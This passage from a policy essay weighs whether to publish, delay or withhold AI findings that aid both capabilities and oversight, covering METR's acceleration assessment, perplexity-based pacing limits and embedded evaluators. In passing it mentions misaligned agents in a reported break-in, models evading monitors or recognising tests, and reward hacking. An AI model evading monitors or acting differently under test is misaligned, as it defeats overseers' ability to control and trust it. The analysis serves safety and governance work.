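The framework was designed for deliberate attackers, but it still applies to capability gains, most of which come from ordinary developers. Leading developers can use almost anything they read and can usually rebuild the code from a description, so withholding code mainly affects smaller teams. Defenders can adopt the finding about penalties on written reasoning quickly, as they would a software patch, since a developer only has to leave the penalty out of the reward. A new auditing tool takes longer to adopt, much as replacing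 locks does.

### Results without the method

A researcher can also announce what a method achieves without explaining how it works. This keeps the details secret while still warning overseers that stronger models are coming. However, other researchers can't check the claim or build on it, and skilled rivals learn that the method is worth looking for.

In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two bird-flu papers but leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. The two research teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. One team's leader had already described the results at a conference. Health researchers could use the details to watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, but officials had no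 workable way to share them only with those researchers. The advisers changed their minds in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published in full within months. Flu researchers had meanwhile paused similar experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

Before announcing a result, anyone who plans to withhold the method should therefore set up a way to share it with the people who need it, because doing so during a public argument is much harder.

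### Delay

A delay is useful only if people use the time to prepare. The best-known trial is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a language model that the company feared would be used to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI published the paper and the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February 2019. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. The company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

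OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study the risks of releasing the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the next largest at 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another partner showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

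During the delay, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do it too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher also announced a copy and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI. By November, larger models than GPT-2 existed, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case. The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the delay worked, since the model may never have been very dangerous.

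In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Both companies were holding back weights, which are expensive to reproduce. An explanation of how training works is harder to hold back, because someone can pass it on in a conversation, and it has no smaller version to release first. A six-month delay can easily become permanent, so whoever delays publishing an explanation should write down at the start what the delay is for, such as finishing an auditing tool, and when it will end.

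### Sharing with a trusted group

Sharing a finding with only a small group keeps it from most people who would use it to advance capabilities, while letting some overseers start work. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them for that purpose.

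Soares did not think interpretability was close to such findings in 2023, and accepted that making the field private would hinder its growth. But Soares expected that a field successful enough to matter for safety would come across serious capability improvements before it had solved the safety problem, and would have to go private before then. Soares also thought it much more important to stop people doing plain capabilities research in the open.

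Several replies discussed whether research could be kept closed in practice. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter asked James Payor, who also favoured keeping research closed, how to do it outside a single organisation. Payor admitted to having no better idea than a single research group. Payor imagined a preprint site where authors choose their readers and readers sign a promise about capabilities, but couldn't picture it working. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher, wanted to start on vetting and non-disclosure agreements early, even ones that rely on honour, because setting them up later would take time when it was most valuable.

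One reader of Soares's post raised the more worrying objection that if cautious researchers withdraw, people who share freely and expect alignment to take care of itself will build the fastest-improving systems. The reader who argued that tools improve through wide use conceded that a closed group could develop a single big insight without much loss. By that reasoning, a network would work better for a new theory of training than for an auditing tool.

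Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted internal rules of this kind in 2022 because insights into making AI more capable can arise during alignment research, according to *Conjecture: Internal Infohazard Policy*. Staff marked every project as secret (for chosen individuals), private (for chosen groups) or public. Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, secret and private projects each had a document listing everyone who knew about them, and one coordinator had access to them all. There is little public evidence of how well the policy worked.

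Secrets get harder to keep as a group grows. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to 21%. A network across several companies would soon have more than 30 members, so a finding shared this way would probably stay secret for months rather than years.

### Sharing with rivals

Sometimes the people who most need a finding work for a rival company or country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working with rivals. Joint research could advance capabilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could also reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. Finally, a rival could sabotage the work, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

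They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. A method for proving how much compute a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model, and protocols mostly consist of what everybody already knows. But shared computing power can serve any purpose, and some tests for dangerous abilities involve national secrets. The ranking covers only risks, because the paper doesn't try to estimate the benefits.

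The United States set a good precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and both countries wanted to avoid an accident.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to companies as well as countries. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but still work together on safety information and standards. It includes certain risk evaluations among the things rivals could gain from sharing, which sounds more hopeful than Bucknall and colleagues' view. Both views can be right, because a test of whether a model lies reveals much less than a test of whether it can help build a biological weapon.

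Bucknall and colleagues don't include basic understanding among the four areas they rate. By their criteria, the finding about penalties on written reasoning would be a good thing to share with a rival, but an explanation of why a training method works would be a poor one, because the rival could use it in its next training run.

### Evaluators only

A laboratory can show a finding to only a few independent evaluators. They then know how fast the laboratory's models are likely to improve, while its rivals learn nothing. The public has to trust the evaluators, as with METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, from which the company redacted much of the evidence. A few evaluators also can't build and test as many tools as a whole field could.

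This option fails if evaluators keep quiet about bad news for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests addressing this problem in staged model releases by having a neutral board decide who gets early access. A similar board could also decide who sees sensitive findings.

### Keeping it inside the organisation

Keeping a finding internal protects it from outsiders, but an organisation that trains large models can still use it to make them more capable. Secrecy also deprives an organisation of outside help. The longest publicly known trial of this option was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the foundations of alignment.

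MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of its results would stay internal unless MIRI specifically decided to release them. MIRI couldn't tell which of two kinds of insight its research would produce. One kind would be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but never makes a computer faster, and MIRI would want to share that widely. The other would be like probability theory, which isn't needed to run an image classifier but was central to the invention of machine learning. Researchers also reported thinking more freely when their work was kept internal, because they didn't have to worry in advance about whether an idea would be dangerous.

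MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback, more difficulty hiring and donors who couldn't see what they were paying for. Two years later, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main project behind the policy had "largely failed". Soares, MIRI's director, didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Secrecy may have played no part in the failure, but it prevented outsiders from helping to find the flaw and from learning much from what happened.

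Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Even a careful review can miss an indirect effect. For example, reviewers would have had little reason to stop the paper on induction heads, which other researchers used in a new design nine months later.

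Google seems to have restricted publication for a different reason. In 2023 it began releasing AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google was concerned that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Mora likewise describes Google DeepMind's later restrictions as a way to keep rivals from profiting from its work.

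The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times reported DeepMind's publishing restrictions in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The restrictions included a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back research that showed its own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

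One can often tell whether a company is withholding a finding for safety or commercial reasons by what it does with the finding. A company worried about speeding up capabilities would keep the finding out of its own training runs, and would want people to know about weaknesses in its models once it had fixed them. By that test, the reported rules at Google were mainly commercial. If a company is among those building the strongest models, using a finding first and publishing it later does little to slow their development.

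OpenAI's motives are harder to separate. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because it made no sense to open-source AI that would become extremely powerful. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details. Secrecy with a commercial motive can still help safety because it slows rivals, but that motive gives the company no reason to share its findings with overseers.

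Secrecy may also drive researchers away. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that in mid-2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed. Staff also mention higher pay elsewhere, low morale and valuable shares in rival companies, so the rules may have had only a small effect.

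### Not doing the work

One way to keep a risky finding from leaking is not to do the research. Stephen Casper told Hobbhahn and Chan that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better to avoid it, and Nanda said much the same. This option suits funders best because they choose projects before anyone has put years into them.

Avoiding a line of research gives up its whole oversight gain, and less careful people may do the work anyway. It also requires someone to recognise in advance that the research is dangerous, which MIRI considered very difficult for basic insights.

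### When several groups have the same finding

Suppose ten groups have a finding that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With three groups, it is 27%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The group most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, even if all of them are careful and mean well. These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that talk to the same people will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the chance that someone publishes closer to 10%.

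If at least six of the ten groups must vote to publish before anyone does, the chance of releasing the harmful finding falls to about 0.015%. If the finding is safe and each group has a 90% chance of recognising that, at least six will vote to publish 99.8% of the time.

A veto creates the opposite problem. Conjecture's rules required every member of a project to agree before it became public. If ten people each have a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless publication, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it.

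Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A forecast of what one publication will do should still discount any capability gain that would have come anyway. But a rule for many people to follow should use Shevlane and Dafoe's question, because if ten groups had the same result and all applied the discount, each could excuse publishing by pointing to the other nine.

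### One finding from start to decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A leading laboratory finds a way to score how much each training document contributed to a skill, at a fiftieth of the usual cost. The laboratory will choose the data for its next large model in four months.

Developers could build a stronger model simply by training on the documents that score best. The method works on any transformer, and a skilled team could rebuild it from a two-page description.

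In models with 1, 3 and 10 billion weights, this way of choosing data cuts the compute needed by factors of 1.30, 1.25 and 1.20. The laboratory assumes 1.2 for its largest models and expects a third of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to overlap with its existing filters. If compute and methods each improve threefold a year, the lead time is

12 × ⅔ × ln(1.2) / ln(9) ≈ 0.7 months

The laboratory estimates a 20% chance that the gain instead grows to 1.5 in large models with no overlap, which would be worth 2.2 months. The average is about one month.

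To estimate the oversight gain, one team hides documents in the training data of ten models to teach them an odd habit. Another team finds the documents in seven models with the new method, but in only three with a word list and a small classifier. If developers trace half of all worrying behaviour and act on 80% of what they find, the new method lets them stop 28% of the problems that bad documents cause, instead of 12%. Ordinary research would take about 20 months to make the same improvement. Bad documents cause perhaps a tenth of the problems that overseers face, so the gain is about two months. This is the weakest of the estimates. Building the tool, testing it and getting developers to adopt it takes 12 months.

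Finally, suppose that capabilities have a 4% chance each month of reaching a level where weak oversight could be catastrophic. In the delay model, a capability gain of a months arrives in month p, and an oversight gain of b months in month q. On average, the finding then narrows the gap at the moment of danger by

b × 0.96^q − a × 0.96^p

Publishing everything now gives 2 × 0.96¹² − 1 × 0.96⁴, or about 0.4 months.

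| Choice | Capability gain | Oversight gain | Average narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything and use it now | 1 month, in month 4 | 2 months, in month 12 | 0.4 months |
| Publish only the results, and use it now | 1 month, in month 4 | 1 month, in month 15 | −0.3 months |
| Keep it internal and use it now | 1 month, in month 4 | 0.5 months, in month 8 | −0.5 months |
| Evaluators and safety teams only, for audits | None | 0.5 months, in month 12 | 0.3 months |
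| Share for audits now, then publish and use it from month 6 | 1 month, in month 10 | 2 months, in month 12 | 0.6 months |
| Shelve it | None | None | 0 |

The worst choice is to use the method but keep it secret, because the strongest models then improve on schedule and most overseers get nothing. The best choice is to share the method first and publish it after six months.

Sharing first also withstands a leak best. If the laboratory tells ten outsiders and each has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, there is a 40% chance that it gets out. An early leak would make sharing first about as good as publishing now. But if the laboratory had meant never to publish, a leak would bring the whole capability gain with only a quarter of the oversight gain. Allowing for that risk lowers the average for that choice from 0.3 months to about zero.

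The top of the ranking stays the same under a more pessimistic assumption about timing. If the monthly chance of danger is 10%, publishing everything now does slight harm (−0.1 months), while sharing first still narrows the gap by 0.2 months.

So the laboratory gives the method to ten named people on safety teams and at outside evaluators, and for six months uses it only for audits. It trains its next model without the method, which wastes roughly a tenth of the training compute.

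 The laboratory also asks a reviewer with no stake in the result to redo every estimate.

During those six months, the laboratory tests the method on a much larger model, because the decision depends most on whether the gain grows with scale. By month 6, publishing would add 1.5 months to the oversight gain that the audits bring anyway, enough to justify a capability gain of up to about 1.4 months. The method would reach that limit if it cut compute by a factor of about 1.3 on top of the existing filters, and the laboratory expects 1.13. If the large test shows a factor below 1.3, the laboratory publishes the method together with the auditing tool and starts using the method to choose data. If the factor is higher, it keeps the method for audits and repeats the calculation. If another group publishes first, the laboratory releases everything immediately, since waiting would then only hold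 back the overseers.

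## Checking progress from outside and limiting its pace

A laboratory that withholds its methods also makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast it is moving. Anyone weighing a finding's effect on capabilities against its effect on oversight needs to know that pace, because the comparison depends on how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. But rivals can also learn how to go faster from the figures that would best show a laboratory's pace. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI handled this conflict differently. Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusual access and then removed most of the evidence from their public report, while OpenAI published one of its own closely guarded measurements.

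### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team relied entirely on interviews with about 15 Anthropic staff and on company data about pre-training, reinforcement learning, compute, headcount and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not ask to try those models.

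METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team, and not all of its members agreed with the central estimate.

The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly that score rose before and after October 2025:

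acceleration = (points per month since October 2025) / (points per month before)

METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

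The width of the range matters to anyone holding a finding. If an oversight tool takes a year to build and progress is actually 1.3 times as fast as before, that year will bring about as much progress as 16 months did at the old pace. If progress is 3 times as fast, it will bring three years' worth.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading of that guess, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, and that help multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Kwa got almost the same number from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa also works at METR and both numbers are rough.

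In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people voted with emoji reactions, and because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run. Staff said that AI mostly assists people and does not yet make major contributions to model training on its own, but they had seen signs that it soon might.

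Someone who watched only Anthropic's public releases would have missed much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

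METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no good evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would slow Anthropic within a year. If that is right, the need to run experiments on large models slows AI-assisted research less than it might seem to. But METR changed its mind several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

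The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose the redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the missing text. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redaction as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

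METR complained that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. McCandlish thought the company had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

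This defence is more convincing for some of the missing evidence than for the rest. A rival that knew which changes had sped up Anthropic's research, or which expected bottlenecks had turned out not to matter, would know where to put its own people. An estimate of how fast algorithms are improving would reveal much less, and it is among the numbers outsiders need most because it is close to g in the lead-time formula. Anthropic has a commercial reason to hide both kinds of evidence, so nobody outside can tell how much of the missing text would be dangerous to publish.

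Someone besides METR could read the full report in confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that Congress should ask to see it and subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator, bound by the same terms as METR, could check METR's interpretation. Neither arrangement would reveal anything to rivals.

Even with the redactions, the public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but most readers would have imagined a lower one, and METR judged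 that the document understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

METR has its own ties to Anthropic. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR criticised the redactions in this case, though it acknowledges that doing so could make it lose access to companies in future.

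### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Later that month, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as loss, so a model with log-perplexity L gives the next token a typical probability of e^−L. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code, which is more predictable than most text, so these figures can't be compared with the losses of about 2 for Gopher and Chinchilla.

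| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki points out that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, even though the differences look small. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, and expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well there.

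Publishing the curve showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. OpenAI published the results without the method, so outsiders can see when progress sped up but not how OpenAI lowered the loss. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the recent fall mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. METR attributes much more of the progress at Anthropic to AI, though it measured benchmark scores after all training, not loss.

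Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for over a year, and when it moved to the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, solutions started arriving one after another. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in research on training, where people have often missed simple ideas for years. He finds a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training conceivable as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

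Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research because a computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply, while an idea about pre-training may need a large and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. In October 2026, agents in Epoch AI's test also failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Still, Pachocki reports that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models. If AI starts producing many findings in quick succession, keeping a single one secret would gain very little time.

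Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. An enforceable milestone needs a number, which could be the share of planted sabotage that a monitor catches when the model writes down no reasoning.

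A falling loss would trigger the limit, but the post doesn't say who would measure it. Each company uses its own test data and its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the document into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it cuts the document into 900. A developer could therefore stay above a limit of 0.95 by switching to larger tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would prevent this, but a developer could also choose test text that its model predicts badly. An outside evaluator would need to choose the text and keep it secret.

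Pachocki also acknowledges that some of the loss comes from unpredictability in the data itself, and that nobody knows how much. If that part is 0.3, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the loss that a better model could still remove. If it is 0.6, the same fall removes 38%. Equal reductions in perplexity could therefore mean very unequal gains in ability, and the later gains would tend to be larger.

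### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling law paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data.

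Kaplan mainly objects that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's Chinese summary, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

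Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure if a limit depends on it, and to shift effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. That could be worse for safety, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so larger pre-trained models seemed to behave better. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because the models also differ in how well they recognise that they are being tested.

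Limits on training compute have problems too. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer, so a limit at that level would have missed them. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research, rather than rely on a single number. Kaplan would also station outside auditors at AI companies and have each company wait before using a new model to build its successor.

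The two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from written reasoning, and had asked for limits that also use other measurements. Kaplan conceded that models with better pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is the loss of oversight that Pachocki wants to prepare for and that critics of recurrent depth feared.

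A limit on benchmark scores could miss progress that a limit on loss would catch. A developer can delay the training that raises a score until after the test, and benchmarks are no longer informative once models get nearly everything right. A rule that takes effect when either measure reaches its limit would be harder to game, because a developer would have to distort both.

### Amodei's essays on pacing

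Dario Amodei made the broader case for slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

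Amodei thought the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because people could learn little about these dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models are much better to study, so an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, a delay is worth more once overseers have models they can learn from, and the same reasoning applies to holding back a single finding.

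The September essay set out three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed laws built on five principles. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains them.

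- Companies would have to assess risks before training or using advanced models internally, as well as before selling them.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block unacceptable ones.
- Evaluators would work inside companies, with access much like an employee's.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a model from building its own successor without people involved.
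- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless its safeguards were good enough.

Risk assessments have a clear trigger but are easy to game. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to fake. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another that it treats as the real one. Independent audits would help, but only if someone other than the company chose the auditor and decided what counts as a pass.

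OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported Amodei's call in September, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers who would slow down. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, but it does not oppose everything in the plan. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The third step would go much further than a hotline, because it would require China's government to accept limits that outsiders could verify.

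Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Others want stronger action, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

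### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a laboratory as an employee. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Their main advantage is that they are there all the time, so they don't have to wait for a company to announce a model, as some reviews do.

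Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. McCandlish says METR's study of acceleration was separate from that programme. A shorter exercise at OpenAI suggests that such access can uncover flaws in oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that in three weeks METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

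Mowshowitz thinks the companies have fallen short of giving evaluators employee-like access, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety wants to protect its trade secrets. Companies can also choose the evaluator, refuse particular requests, redact the results and end the arrangement. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A bank can't normally cancel part of an inspection. For evaluators to have standing similar to bank inspectors, a law would have to guarantee their access and protect them from losing it when they report bad news.

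Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them, and employees who aren't sure what they may share will tend to say less. A company that wants evaluators to succeed should write down in advance what employees may share with them, and let evaluators interview employees without a manager present. It should also tell evaluators when it disciplines an employee over contact with them.

### A threshold for accelerated research

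Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, which the company reaches if it observes or expects such a speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

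On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

A threshold that includes expectations prevents a company from waiting for conclusive proof, which might arrive too late. But expectations are easy to adjust, and Anthropic makes the decision itself, using data that outsiders mostly can't see. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could choose a faster period as its baseline, credit more of the speed-up to hiring, or rely on the benchmark analysis that gives 1.1 and ignore the one that gives 2.9. Fixing the baseline, the index and the method of analysis in advance would remove most of that freedom. METR's central estimate would then have been harder to dismiss, even with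 a wide range around it.

### Waiting before building the next model

Anthropic has begun a small version of the waiting period Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

The rule can slow progress only by a limited amount. Suppose each model takes 60 days to build with the help of the one before, and the company does nothing during the wait. The pace then falls to

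60 / (60 + length of the wait in days)

of what it was, or 81% for a wait of 14 days, 50% for 60 days and 40% for 90 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. That is especially hard to judge for findings about how models work. During the 14 days, a team could use the new model to develop a better way of tracing skills to training documents, and call it alignment research because it helps find documents that teach deception. The company could then use the same method to choose better training data. To close this gap, the exemption's terms would have to cover how the company uses a result as well as why it started the work. A company could also avoid the wait by claiming that a new model doesn't advance the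 frontier, so an evaluator should decide that too.

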